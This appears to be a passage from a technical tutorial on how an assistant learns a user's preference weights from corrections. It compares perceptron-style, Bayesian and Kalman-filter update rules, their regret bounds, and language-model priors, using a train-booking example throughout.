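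All four rules remove the regret on this list, although none of their estimates comes close to the true ratio of "direct" to "cheap", which is 1.67. The differences in the table come mostly from the settings. With η = 0.13, for instance, the additive rule would have moved the estimate further than the passive-aggressive rule did.

### How informative a correction has to be

To prove that a rule will eventually choose well, one has to assume something about how much the corrections help. Shivaswamy and Joachims compare the utility the user gained by correcting the output with the most they could have gained. Feedback is strictly α-informative if

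w*·Δ ≥ α × (regret of the agent's output)

in every round, for some α between 0 and 1. If the assistant shows A and the user picks B, they gain the full 0.44 and α is 1. If they pick C instead, they gain 0.41, and α is 0.41/0.44, or about 0.93. The user didn't find the best train, but they recovered nearly all the lost utility.

Real corrections will sometimes fall short of any fixed α, so the general definition includes a slack term, ξ, for each round:

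w*·Δ = α × (regret) − ξ.

If the assistant shows B and the user mistakenly replaces it with A, the user loses 0.44. B had no regret, so ξ is also 0.44. Slack can also arise when the user makes no correction. For example, if the assistant shows A and the user leaves it unchanged, ξ is 0.22 when α is 0.5. Slack is negative when a correction is better than α requires.

The agent doesn't need to know α or ξ, which appear only in the analysis. A weaker condition only has to hold on average over what the user might do. A user who replaces A with B nine times out of ten, and otherwise leaves A unchanged, gains 0.396 on average, which satisfies this condition with α = 0.9 and no slack.

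### A limit on regret

The preference perceptron's average regret over T rounds, with weights that start at zero, can't exceed

(1/αT) Σξ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

R is the maximum length of any option's feature vector, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true preference vector. The proof tracks the length of the estimate and how far it has moved in the direction of w*. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), an early version of Shivaswamy and Joachims's work, gave this argument, which has four steps.

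1. **The estimate grows slowly.** Adding Δ to ŵ changes its squared length by 2ŵ·Δ + ‖Δ‖². The agent showed the option it scored highest, so ŵ·Δ is zero or negative. Two vectors of length at most R differ by at most 2R, so ‖Δ‖² is at most 4R². After T rounds the squared length is at most 4R²T, and the length is at most 2R√T.

2. **Useful corrections move the estimate towards w\*.** The final estimate is the sum of all the Δs. Its product with w* is therefore the sum of w*·Δ over all rounds, which is the total utility the user gained by correcting the agent.

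3. **The first fact limits the second.** By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The total gain from corrections is therefore at most 2R‖w*‖√T.

4. **Gains limit regret.** By the definition of α-informative feedback, the total gain equals α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Substituting this into step 3 and dividing by αT gives the bound.

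The bound holds wherever the options come from, even if they change every round or someone chooses them to make the agent fail.

Suppose that R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, α is 0.5, and there is no slack. The bound is then 4/√T, which is 0.4 after 100 rounds. It takes 1,600 rounds to reach 0.1, and few people will correct a travel assistant that many times. The largest possible regret in a single round is 2, so the bound after 100 rounds is a fifth of the worst case. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that regret can't stay above a fixed level indefinitely, and that halving the regret may take four times as many rounds.

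Steps 1 to 3 also limit how often the user has to intervene. Suppose the user never makes a mistake and corrects the agent only when the gain is at least 0.2. After n corrections, the total gain is at least 0.2n, but step 3 limits it to 2√n, so n can't exceed 100. The bound that Crammer and colleagues prove for the uncapped passive-aggressive rule is also 100, if that rule starts from zero too. In theory, then, choosing the size of each step more carefully doesn't reduce the number of corrections in the worst case.

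### Whether any rule can do better

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no learning rule can improve on 1/√T in general. In their construction, the two options in each round differ only in a feature that has never come up before. The user prefers whichever option the agent doesn't show, and the feature's true weight has size 1/√T, so the agent loses 2/√T every round. Each correction identifies the best option, so α is 1 and the perceptron's upper bound is also 2/√T.

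However, the construction needs a new feature in every round, whereas the train assistant always has the same three. Shivaswamy and Joachims left open whether a better result is possible with a fixed number of features, and it is. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization (2025)* explains why one might expect this when the user always picks the best available option. Such a choice carries more information about w* than the feedback in general online learning problems, for which 1/√T is optimal.

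*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for which the total gain from corrections stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. The user doesn't have to pick the best option, as long as no correction makes things worse. The limit is proportional to the number of features, and is about 62 for three features if the options and w* have length at most 1. The perceptron's limit on the same total, 2√T after T rounds, is lower for about the first 970 rounds. The newer rule also has to maintain a matrix that records how much it has learned about each combination of features, so it belongs with the second-order rules rather than the four above.

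Later work focuses on how the limit grows with the number of features. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, showed that it need only grow with the square root of that number, the best possible rate, when the user always picks the best option. But the proven limit is about two million times that square root, and the method needs an impractical amount of computation. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an efficient method can match the rate. Sakaue's method has another drawback for an agent with readable weights. It draws each recommendation at random from a distribution over the options rather than deriving it from a single estimate of the user's utility, so a reviewer would have no ŵ to inspect. Cai and colleagues' rule does keep a single estimate.

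### The additive rule as a Bayesian estimate

The additive rule also follows from Bayes' rule, given some simplifying assumptions. Losey and colleagues derived it for their robot arm by looking for the maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable preference vector given the prior and the corrections so far.

They start with a Gaussian prior centred on the robot's initial estimate, ŵ₀. It gives each weight the same variance, s², so its logarithm is −‖w − ŵ₀‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. With their approximation of the likelihood's denominator, the probability of a correction is proportional to exp(w·Δ). Adding the logarithms, the most probable w is the one that maximises

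Σ w·Δ − ‖w − ŵ₀‖²/(2s²).

The first term rewards weights that favour the corrected outputs, and the second penalises distance from the starting point. At the maximum the gradient is zero, which means that ΣΔ = (w − ŵ₀)/s². Rearranging gives

ŵ = ŵ₀ + s² ΣΔ.

Each new correction adds s²Δ to the previous estimate. This is the additive rule with a step size equal to the prior variance.

The result lets a designer interpret η in terms of how much users' weights vary. A step size of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 for each weight. If most users' weights are closer than that to the starting estimate, η should be smaller. Losey and colleagues leave β out of this formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. With β included, the step size is βs², so corrections from a more reliable user should move the estimate further. At β = 5, a step size of 0.1 implies a standard deviation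 of 0.14. The user's true weight on "direct" is 0.4 above the assistant's estimate, so they would be a very unusual traveller under this prior.

A drawback of this approximation is that the implied variance stays at s², whereas a full posterior normally narrows as evidence accumulates. The logarithm of exp(w·Δ) is linear in w, and adding a linear term to the logarithm of a Gaussian moves its centre without changing its width. The thousandth correction therefore moves the estimate as far as the first did. The logarithm of the Bradley-Terry likelihood instead flattens out once w already explains the correction, so the logistic rule takes smaller steps in that case.

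### Results with simulated users

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested several rules on web search and film recommendation. The search data came from Yahoo! and contained relevance ratings for query-page pairs. The film data contained a million ratings by 6,040 people. They used the ratings from half of these people to compute features for each film, and treated the other half as the users whose preferences the rules had to learn. For the noise-free experiments, they fitted a w* to the ratings and simulated users whose corrections followed it exactly. These experiments show how fast the rules learn under ideal conditions.

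The additive rule usually reduced regret substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds. Lowering α, the minimum quality of corrections, from 1 to 0.1 makes the regret bound ten times as large, but the measured difference in regret was much smaller. One reason is that the simulated users often made better corrections than α required.

With the small constant step size that their theory calls for, Shivaswamy and Joachims found the multiplicative and additive rules almost indistinguishable. They also tried a step size that starts high and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, though they have no proof for it. For features between 0 and 1, it starts at the 0.5 used in the train example. With this step size, the multiplicative rule did slightly better in the early rounds, and after that the two were mostly comparable.

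In theory, the multiplicative rule should have an advantage when there are many features and only a few matter. Its regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the additive rule's bound depends on the length of the feature vectors, which can grow with the square root of that number. With 1,000 features between 0 and 1, only one of which the user cares about, and α = 0.5, the multiplicative bound is about 29/√T. The additive bound is 63/√T, even when tightened using the fact that no entry of Δ can exceed 1. With the train assistant's three features and w*, the additive rule has the lower bound, at 2.1/√T compared with 5.4/√T for the multiplicative rule.

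Some systems can't update after every correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims also tested a version of the additive rule that saves up feature differences for k rounds and then adds them all at once. The proven bound gets worse by a factor of √k, which is about 7 for k = 50. In the experiments, larger batches slowed learning by much less than that. But the weights in those experiments started at zero. Batching is riskier for an assistant with a good starting estimate, because the assistant repeats the same mistake until the next update and then adds up all the repeated corrections. With η = 0.1, ten moves of B above A would put C first. Dividing the sum by the number of corrections avoids this.

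The largest difference was between the additive rule and a dueling bandit, an algorithm that looks for better weights by trial and error. The bandit changes its weights in a random direction, mixes the results from the old and new weights into one list, and takes a small step in that direction if the user prefers the new results. On web search, the additive rule needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what the bandit achieved in about 28,000, even though Shivaswamy and Joachims tried 25 combinations of the bandit's settings and reported the best. Most random directions are nearly useless when there are many features, whereas Δ comes from a person who knows what they want. The gap would probably be smaller with three features, but it suggests that the information in a correction matters far more than any refinement of the step size.

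They also compared the additive rule with a support vector machine that they periodically retrained on all the corrections so far. Without noise, the additive rule did much better on films and about as well on web search. The search experiment took about 20 minutes with the additive rule and 20 hours with retraining. Retraining a handful of weights would take almost no time on a modern computer, so computing time is no longer a reason to avoid it. The accuracy results are better evidence than the running times that a simple update can be enough.

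### When to use each rule

The additive rule is a sensible default for a short list of features on similar scales. It has a proven bound, and its updates are easy to check by hand. The scales matter because each weight changes in proportion to the difference in its feature. If the designer recorded journey time in minutes and directness as 0 or 1, saving half an hour would move the time weight thirty times as far as choosing a direct route would move the directness weight. The logistic and passive-aggressive rules have the same problem, since they also change the weights in proportion to Δ.

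The multiplicative rule suits an agent with hundreds of features, most of them irrelevant to any one user, as long as every weight starts well above zero. It is a poor choice if the starting estimate comes from a questionnaire that lets users mark a feature as unimportant. A user who marked "direct" as unimportant and later changed their mind could never correct the assistant by reranking.

The logistic rule is the best of the four for an agent that stores corrections and goes through them more than once, or that asks users to compare pairs of options it has no strong view about. The rule needs a value for β, but a rough value is enough if the agent learns only from corrections to its top choice, because the step then varies by at most a factor of two.

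The passive-aggressive rule suits users who expect a correction to take effect immediately. Someone who has just moved B above A will be annoyed if the assistant lists A first the next time the same trains come up, which would happen under the additive rule with any step size below 0.04. The cap should be large enough for a typical correction to take full effect and small enough that a swap between two nearly identical trains can't change the estimate drastically. A cap of 0.12 meets both conditions in the train example.

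## Update rules that keep track of uncertainty

A single estimate does not record how much evidence supports each weight. The train assistant may have watched a user choose between fares fifty times and never seen them decide whether to change trains, but ŵ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would look the same if all three weights were guesses. A Bayesian rule instead keeps a probability distribution over preference vectors, so it can make large changes to weights with little evidence behind them and only small changes to the others.

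After n corrections c₁ to cₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(c₁ | w) × … × P(cₙ | w).

*Agentic-Priors* (2026) notes that the prior, P(w), is all the agent has before the user has made any choices. The source of the prior therefore matters a lot for new users.

### Why the posterior has no simple formula

If the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian, so is the posterior, because their logarithms are quadratic and the sum of two quadratics is another quadratic. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), which models a person judging search results one by one, uses this Gaussian update. The posterior's precision, the reciprocal of its variance, is the sum of the prior's precision and the measurement's. A weight with a variance of 0.04 has a precision of 25. Measuring it once with a noise variance of 0.05 adds 20, so the variance falls to 1/45, or about 0.022, whatever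 the measured value is.

Multiplying a Gaussian prior by the logistic likelihood σ(βw·Δ) produces a skewed distribution, because the logarithm of the likelihood is almost linear for values of w that contradict the correction and almost flat for values that explain it well. Each further correction changes the shape again. The agent has to approximate the posterior because no fixed number of parameters describes it exactly and its normalizing constant is an integral with no general formula.

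### Grids and samples

The most direct method is to list candidate vectors and apply Bayes' rule to each one. The explicit program in the flight-booking task does this. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe its grid, which gives each of four features a weight of -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, for at most 625 combinations. After each choice, the program multiplies every vector's probability by the likelihood of that choice and rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting probabilities are exact for the listed vectors and don't depend on the order of the choices.

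Suppose the train assistant considers the 21 weightings that sum to one in steps of 0.2, all equally probable at first. When the user moves B above A, the likelihood of that correction with β = 5 ranges from 0.12 for someone who cares only about price to 0.99 for someone who cares only about direct trains. The average weights shift from a third each to (0.23, 0.35, 0.41). The new weights put C slightly ahead of B because the flat prior ignores what the assistant already knew about this user's attitude to fares.

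Utility is linear in the weights, so a journey's expected utility is its score under the average weight vector. An assistant that maximises expected utility therefore recommends the same train whether or not it is sure of that average. But its uncertainty determines how far the next correction moves the average.

Losey and colleagues measured the benefit of tracking uncertainty in a simulation small enough to represent the belief on a grid. A robot carried a cup, and the user wanted it closer to the table. The weight on this feature was either 0 or 1, and the robot initially gave the true value, 1, a probability of only 10%. The researchers compared a full belief over the two values with the additive rule, which keeps only a point estimate, and chose the step size so that both methods agreed after the first correction. Normalised regret was 0.55 for the full belief and 0.62 for the point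 estimate, a difference they considered negligible compared with the gap between either method and a robot that learned nothing. Neither robot sought out information, so the comparison leaves out one of the main uses of a belief. But the task was also easy for the full belief, because there was one unknown weight and only two candidate values, one of which was correct.

Grids soon become too large. With 20 features and five values for each, a grid has 95 trillion vectors. Sampling avoids this by drawing perhaps a thousand vectors from the prior and weighting each by the likelihood of the corrections. After many corrections, however, a few samples carry nearly all the weight, and the agent needs new ones close to them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) finds them by a random walk that visits probable vectors more often, but the agent has to run it again after every correction.

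### A Gaussian fitted at the peak

Laplace's method replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that matches it near its peak. The agent finds the most probable vector and measures how sharply the log posterior curves there, with sharper curvature giving a smaller variance.

The Gaussian has a mean, which serves as ŵ, and a covariance matrix, P. The diagonal entries of P are the variances of the weights, and the other entries describe how errors in two weights go together. Suppose the train assistant starts with variances of 0.01 for "cheap" and 0.04 for "quick" and "direct", and no covariances. This means it thinks it knows the price weight to within about 0.1 and the other two to within about 0.2. After one correction, the peak is at

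w = ŵ + β(1 − p)PΔ, where p = σ(βw·Δ).

This resembles the logistic rule, with P in place of a single step size. But p is now the probability under the new vector, so the agent has to solve for w, which takes a few iterations. With β = 5 the answer is (0.591, 0.326, 0.188), and the variance of "direct" falls from 0.04 to 0.032.

The curvature also shows how much information a correction contains. Under Laplace's approximation, a correction narrows the distribution as much as a measurement of w·Δ with noise variance 1/(β²p(1 − p)). This variance is at least 4/β², or 0.16 for β = 5.

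With linear utilities, a Gaussian prior and the logistic likelihood, the posterior always has a single peak, so a Gaussian is a reasonable approximation to it. If two people with different tastes shared an account, the posterior would still have one peak, somewhere between their tastes. A more accurate approximation wouldn't help, because the likelihood assumes only one user.

### The Kalman step

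A Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the mean and covariance without searching for a peak. It can treat a correction as a measurement of how far the corrected option leads the agent's own. If the measured lead is m and the noise variance is r, the update is

K = PΔ / (Δ·PΔ + r)

ŵ ← ŵ + K(m − ŵ·Δ)

P ← P − K(PΔ)ᵀ.

K is the gain, a list of step sizes, one for each weight. The update multiplies K by the surprise, which is the difference between the measured lead and the lead the agent expected. Δ·PΔ is the variance of the expected lead. When this variance is small compared with r, the agent relies more on its estimate than on the correction, so the gain is small.

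Suppose the user moves B above A, and the assistant takes this to mean that B leads A by 0.1, with a noise variance of 0.05.

1. Multiplying each entry of Δ = (-0.4, 0.3, 1.0) by the variance of its weight gives PΔ = (-0.004, 0.012, 0.040).
2. The variance of the expected lead, Δ·PΔ, is 0.0452. Adding the noise gives 0.0952.
3. Dividing PΔ by 0.0952 gives a gain of (-0.042, 0.126, 0.420).
4. The old estimate had B behind by 0.05, so the surprise is 0.15.
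5. The new estimate is about (0.594, 0.319, 0.163).

B now leads A by 0.02, and C stays last. The weight on "cheap" fell by only 0.006, a tenth of the rise in the weight on "direct", because the assistant's estimate of it was already fairly certain. The additive rule, which treats every weight as equally uncertain, would have lowered it by 0.04 with a step size of 0.1. The variance of "direct" fell from 0.04 to about 0.023, while the variance of "cheap" hardly changed.

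The correction also creates covariances. The covariance between "quick" and "direct" is now -0.005, because B was both faster and more direct, and the assistant can't tell which advantage persuaded the user. If later evidence lowers the weight on "quick", the filter will raise the weight on "direct". None of the four single-estimate rules can reinterpret an earlier correction in this way.

If every weight had the same variance, s², the gain would be Δ/(‖Δ‖² + r/s²), which points along Δ, as the additive step does. This is the passive-aggressive rule with a constant added to ‖Δ‖², which Crammer and colleagues proposed as one remedy for oversized steps. In the filter, that constant is r/s², the ratio of the noise to the agent's initial uncertainty.

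Unequal variances help only if they are accurate. In this example they are inaccurate, since the user's true weight on "cheap" is 0.3, three standard deviations below the estimate. The filter changes that weight too little, so the additive rule gets slightly closer to the truth on price.

### When the user reverses the correction

Now suppose the user moves A back above B, which the filter takes to mean that B trails by 0.1.

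| Rule | After B moves above A | After A moves back | Variance of "direct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, η = 0.1 | (0.560, 0.330, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | not tracked |
| Kalman | (0.594, 0.319, 0.163) | (0.597, 0.309, 0.128) | 0.040, then 0.023, then 0.017 |

The additive rule subtracts exactly what it added. The filter ranks A first again but does not return to its original estimate, because the two measurements average to a tie between A and B, while the original estimate had A ahead by 0.05. The gain on "direct" has also dropped from 0.42 to 0.28, so later corrections of this kind move the estimate less.

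In the last column, the assistant has become more certain even though the user has contradicted themselves. The covariance in this filter depends on Δ and r but not on which option the user preferred, so a user who reverses their preference between the same two options twenty times makes the assistant as confident as one who never wavers. A distribution over a grid can respond differently to contradictions. In tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues, the explicit program's beliefs mostly recovered by the fifth round if one of the user's choices was random, but remained uncertain if three were.

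Contradictory corrections also count as evidence under the logistic likelihood. With β = 5, a move followed by its reversal is 2.7 times as probable under ŵ as under w*, because ŵ makes the two trains nearly equal and w* does not. An agent that assumes a fixed β therefore interprets inconsistency as indifference, even if the user was only careless.

### The extended Kalman filter

The lead of 0.1 in the worked example is arbitrary, since the user only said that B was better, not by how much. If the assistant already had B ahead by 0.44, further evidence for B would pull the lead down towards 0.1. This can happen when the agent asks questions or replays old corrections, but not when it learns only from corrections to its top choice.

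*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids this problem with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates a curved relationship with a straight line at the current estimate. The filter predicts the probability p of the observed preference and compares it with 1, so the surprise, 1 − p, is always positive. The gain uses βp(1 − p)Δ in place of Δ. Evidence for B can therefore only increase B's lead.

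The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is a half and approaches zero when p is close to 0 or 1. Zhou and Biyik note that the filter therefore changes little or not at all when it is already confident. That is sensible if the estimate is right, but p is also close to 0 when the estimate is confidently wrong. Suppose the assistant uses β = 20 and starts from the weights (1, 0, 0), which ignore everything except price. The probability of moving B above A is then 0.03%. With the same variances as before and Zhou and Biyik's constant noise variance of 0.07, the filter would raise the weight on "direct" by less than 0.01, whereas Laplace's method would raise it by about 0.36. For a short list of weights, the extra iterations of Laplace's method are worthwhile.

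The filter's speed matters more for the large models that Zhou and Biyik studied. They represented preferences with a neural network and ran the filter on 200 combinations of its parameters. In 12 robot-control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the filter predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, including Laplace's method and MCMC, and training was over 40 times as fast as with MCMC. In a smaller test on one task, the filter had the lowest calibration error, which is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. However, the simulated annotators chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so the main results only cover cases where the filter's likelihood is correct. None of the methods predicted labels from a crowd of human annotators well.

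### Turning the standard correction rule into a filter

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, showed how to rewrite the additive rule as a Kalman filter. They replaced the step size with a gain matrix:

ŵ ← ŵ + KΔ.

They model the user's preferences as constant apart from small random changes. These changes add to the covariance before each correction and let the filter follow preferences that drift. The measurement is the full set of features of the corrected path, which they assume are the features of the user's ideal path plus Gaussian noise. The robot's prediction is the features of its own path, so the surprise is Δ. The gain also depends on a matrix, H, that describes how the best path's features would change if each weight changed slightly.

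This model assumes more than the additive rule does, which requires only that a correction improve on the robot's path. It also requires options that vary smoothly. In a list of three trains, a slight change in the weights almost always leaves the same train ranked first, so H is zero and the filter would not update its estimate. Treating the correction as a measurement of the lead, as in the worked example, avoids this problem.

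Losey and O'Malley tested the idea on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The robot had to learn two weights, one for passing over a laptop and one for passing over a table, across 48 arrangements of its starting position and the two objects. They deliberately violated their own assumption about noise by making the corrections biased and incomplete. In each correction, the simulated user moved only the point with the largest error towards the ideal path. For a fair comparison, they set the additive rule's step size in each round to the average of the filter's gains.

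The filter reached more accurate weights and lower regret than the additive rule. A version that also chose the most informative arrangement for each correction did well too, especially when one weight started nearly right (0.9 instead of 1, with a variance of 0.01) and the other was unknown (0 instead of -1, with a variance of 1).

These results support tracking uncertainty even when the noise is not Gaussian. But the bias was mild, since every correction still pointed towards the ideal path, and there were no human participants. In the second test, the starting variances also correctly reflected which weight was more reliable. The train assistant's variances show that a designer can't assume this.

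### The second-order preference perceptron

Shivaswamy and Joachims arrived at a similar rule without using probabilities. Their second-order preference perceptron keeps a matrix, A, that starts as a small multiple, ε, of the identity matrix. Each correction changes both the matrix and the weights:

A ← A + γΔΔᵀ

ŵ ← ŵ + A⁻¹Δ.

The matrix A behaves like a precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance matrix. It grows in the directions that corrections have already covered, so the steps in those directions shrink. With ε and γ both set to 10, the first move of B above A produces a step of 0.044 along Δ, and the tenth produces one of 0.007. This shrinkage would not affect a correction involving entirely different features. If a step takes the weights outside a fixed region, the rule then brings them back inside. The computation this operation requires grows with the cube of the number of features,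 which is trivial for three weights but not for thousands.

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that, for a class of losses that penalise large shortfalls in utility more than proportionally, the rule's average regret falls in proportion to log(T)/T when the feedback is α-informative without slack. This is much faster than 1/√T, although the bound also grows with the number of features. Ordinary regret showed a similar pattern in their noise-free experiments, but the proof does not cover it.

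Mistakes weaken this advantage. The bound includes both each round's slack and its square, and in the squared term a mistake that produces a slack of 0.44 counts four times as much as one that produces 0.22. With noisy feedback, the second-order rule performed almost identically to a simpler rule with steadily shrinking steps on web search, and kept only some of its advantage on films. The second-order rule also depends on γ, which controls how quickly the steps shrink. It performed worse when γ was far too high or too low, and the range that worked was much narrower for films than for web search. Of the values tried, 1 was best in both cases. The rule is therefore most attractive when corrections are reliable and the designer can tune γ on realistic data.

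### Acting cautiously and asking useful questions

An agent that tracks its uncertainty can avoid options that might turn out badly. Losey and O'Malley's cautious robot looks for a path with a good worst-case score across its estimate and several vectors one standard deviation away from it. With the assistant's original estimate, this rule would choose train A, whose worst score is 0.54, over train B, whose worst score is 0.38.

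But as with flags, the cautious choice depends on how the designer recorded the features. If the list had "needs a change" instead of "direct", A's worst score would be 0.33 and B's would be 0.36, so the cautious choice would be B. The robot's feature has a natural zero, such as spending no time above the laptop, but a train is either direct or not, and neither is an obvious zero. Comparing each journey with the best alternative under the same weights is safer. A could then score up to 0.15 below the best alternative and B up to 0.25 below, whichever way the designer recorded the feature.

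An agent can also use its uncertainty to choose questions. Because the Kalman covariance doesn't depend on the answer, Losey and O'Malley's robot could calculate in advance which arrangement would reduce the covariance most. Zhou and Biyik instead used expected information gain, which is how unpredictable the answer is overall minus how unpredictable it would remain if the agent knew the weights.

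Suppose ŵ and w* are the only candidates and are equally probable, with β = 5. Asking the user to choose between A and B yields 0.19 bits of expected information, while asking about B and C yields only 0.004 bits. The answer to the second question is harder to predict (57% to 43%, compared with 67% to 33%), but only because both candidates give B and C nearly equal value. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, information gain was the only one of three selection methods that did at least as well as random questions for all five learning methods. If the agent's belief includes how preferences vary together across users, one answer can also inform it about preferences it never asked about, as *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) points out.

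### False confidence

A wrong likelihood can cause lasting errors under these rules, because the agent takes smaller steps as it becomes more certain. Suppose ten reranks of B above A arrive before the assistant updates, and the user meant all of them. A filter that treats each one as a lead of 0.1 ends with a weight of 0.22 on "direct" and a standard deviation of 0.09. The true weight, 0.5, is then three standard deviations from the estimate, up from two before the corrections. The true lead is 0.44, so the assistant has counted ten correct reranks as evidence against the true value.

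Laplace's method with β = 5 gives an estimate of 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.14, a range that easily includes the true value. It still leaves the price weight at 0.57 because the prior on that weight was too narrow. The worked example's noise variance of 0.05 was also too low. By the 4/β² limit, a variance that low requires a β of about 9 or more. For a user with β = 5, it overstates the information in each correction by a factor of at least three.

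Multiplying likelihoods causes the same problem when corrections share a cause. If someone picks direct trains on three trips because they have a heavy suitcase, those choices are not three independent signs of a lasting preference. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses such connections by assigning a likelihood to the whole sequence of corrections. Another approach is to estimate β as well as w, with the aim of making the robot learn less from corrections that none of its weight vectors explain well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested this approach against a fixed β.

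A designer who has not checked the likelihood against real corrections should choose a small β or a large r. This slows learning, but it keeps the variances large enough for later corrections to undo an early mistake.

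## Learning when corrections are few

An assistant can be short of corrections for several reasons. A new user hasn't made any yet, so the first recommendations depend entirely on the starting estimate. Another user may have booked fifty trips and corrected only two of them. Someone else may correct the assistant all the time, but only on a route where every train is direct, so the weight on "direct" stays at its starting value.

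A lack of variation in a feature is the easiest shortage to overlook, because the assistant seems to be doing well. Its error on "direct" causes no regret until the user travels somewhere that requires a connection. A Kalman filter that started with no covariances between weights would show this lack of information, because the variance of the weight on "direct" would still be 0.04 after a hundred corrections in which that feature didn't vary.

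### What silence does to the regret bound

If the user leaves a poor output alone, Δ is zero, so that round's slack term in the preference perceptron's regret bound becomes

ξ = α × (regret).

The slack in a silent round is α times that round's regret. The bound divides the total slack by αT, so each silent round adds its regret divided by T to the bound. Suppose the assistant shows A a hundred times and the user corrects it ten times. The ninety silent rounds add 90 × 0.44/100, or 0.396, to both the average regret and the bound. The inequality holds in those rounds whatever the assistant does, so it doesn't limit their regret.

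The prospects are better if silence falls at random. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, prove a bound on expected regret for users whose corrections are informative only on average. If a user corrects each poor output with probability q, the average gain is at least qα times the regret, with no slack. Putting qα in place of α makes the bound 1/q times as large. A small change to the proof improves on this. Silent rounds leave ŵ alone, so its squared length grows with the number of corrections, which is at most about qT, and the bound becomes

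2R‖w*‖ / (α√(qT)).

If R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.1 after 1,600 rounds when the user corrects every poor output, and after 16,000 when the user corrects one in ten. The assistant needs the same number of corrections in both cases, but they take ten times as many rounds to arrive in the second.

Even people with a reason to respond often stay silent. In the web-search study by Shivaswamy and Joachims, about a quarter of the queries produced no correction. Silence is also unlikely to be random. Someone who never checks bookings made in a hurry will miss the same mistake every time, so an assistant can learn about it only from another source.

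### A better starting point

The initial estimate for a new user usually comes from a population prior. The designer collects choices from earlier users, estimates the average weights and how they vary from person to person, and starts each new user at the average. This assumes that the new user resembles the earlier ones and faces a similar task. It also requires data that a new service doesn't have.

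When corrections are few, a language model can supply an initial guess at a person's preferences. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein asked a language model how much a given person would pay for each feature, for example to save an hour of travel. They asked about money because it is a familiar scale, while utility weights have no natural units. They then used a formula to convert the amounts into weights, took those weights as the mean of a Gaussian prior, and updated the prior with Bayes' rule after each choice.

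They tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 test users from each. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, supplied the priors. The London data came from real trips, and the rest came from surveys with hypothetical options. The table shows how often each prior predicted a user's choice before the assistant had seen any of that user's other choices.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language-model prior | Population prior | Surveyed users the language-model prior is worth |
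|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 |

The last column gives the number of surveyed users at which a population prior starts to outperform the language model's prior on log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. On every dataset except beer, the language-model prior was no more accurate than a population prior built from about six surveyed users. The large improvements on the two travel datasets are also partly due to an uninformed prior that did worse than guessing. A company that can survey a few dozen customers should do that instead of relying on a language-model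 prior.

The user's own choices soon compensate for a poor prior. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single choice. On the Chinese car survey, the gap shrank to between one and three points, and on the other three datasets, a gap of two to four points remained after six to twelve choices. But these users answered every time. If a user rarely answered, the assistant would depend on its prior for much longer.

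After the first choice, learning was slower with the language-model prior than with the population prior because the language-model prior gave every weight the same variance and no covariances. People differ a lot on some preferences and hardly at all on others, and some preferences tend to go together. A population covariance captures both facts, so each choice mainly moves the weights most likely to be wrong. When Arcanjo, Li and Stein combined the language model's mean with the population covariance, learning was faster on six of the seven datasets. For credit cards, accuracy after eleven choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%, almost level with the full population prior. However, that covariance comes from the data that the language model was supposed to replace.

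Telling the language model about the user's circumstances made the prior more accurate for travel and beer, but slightly less accurate for cars and credit cards. The choice of model mattered little, except that Gemma 3 12B gave implausibly large sums of money. Its log-loss was worse than that of the uninformed prior on two of the three datasets where the researchers tried it. A designer should check the stated amounts before using them.

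### Sharing across users

A service with no survey can also learn about its population as users arrive. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, studied a tutoring assistant with six teaching styles. Each student asks 24 questions, choosing between two answers in different styles each time, and does not return after the last one. A student's utility is a weighted sum of features, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

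The CODuel algorithm fits a mixture of Gaussians to the choices of all earlier students and uses it as the prior for the next one. The mixture includes a broad component for students unlike any seen before, which has a weight of at least 20/(20 + n) after n students. CODuel uses the shared prior only while it predicts earlier students' choices better than a learner that starts afresh with each student.

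Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on three groups of 350 simulated students. It removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that came from showing random pairs of answers, while the same learner without sharing removed 27% to 30%. The benefit of sharing grew as the population model improved. Avoidable regret was 14% to 16% lower than without sharing for the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% lower for the last quarter.

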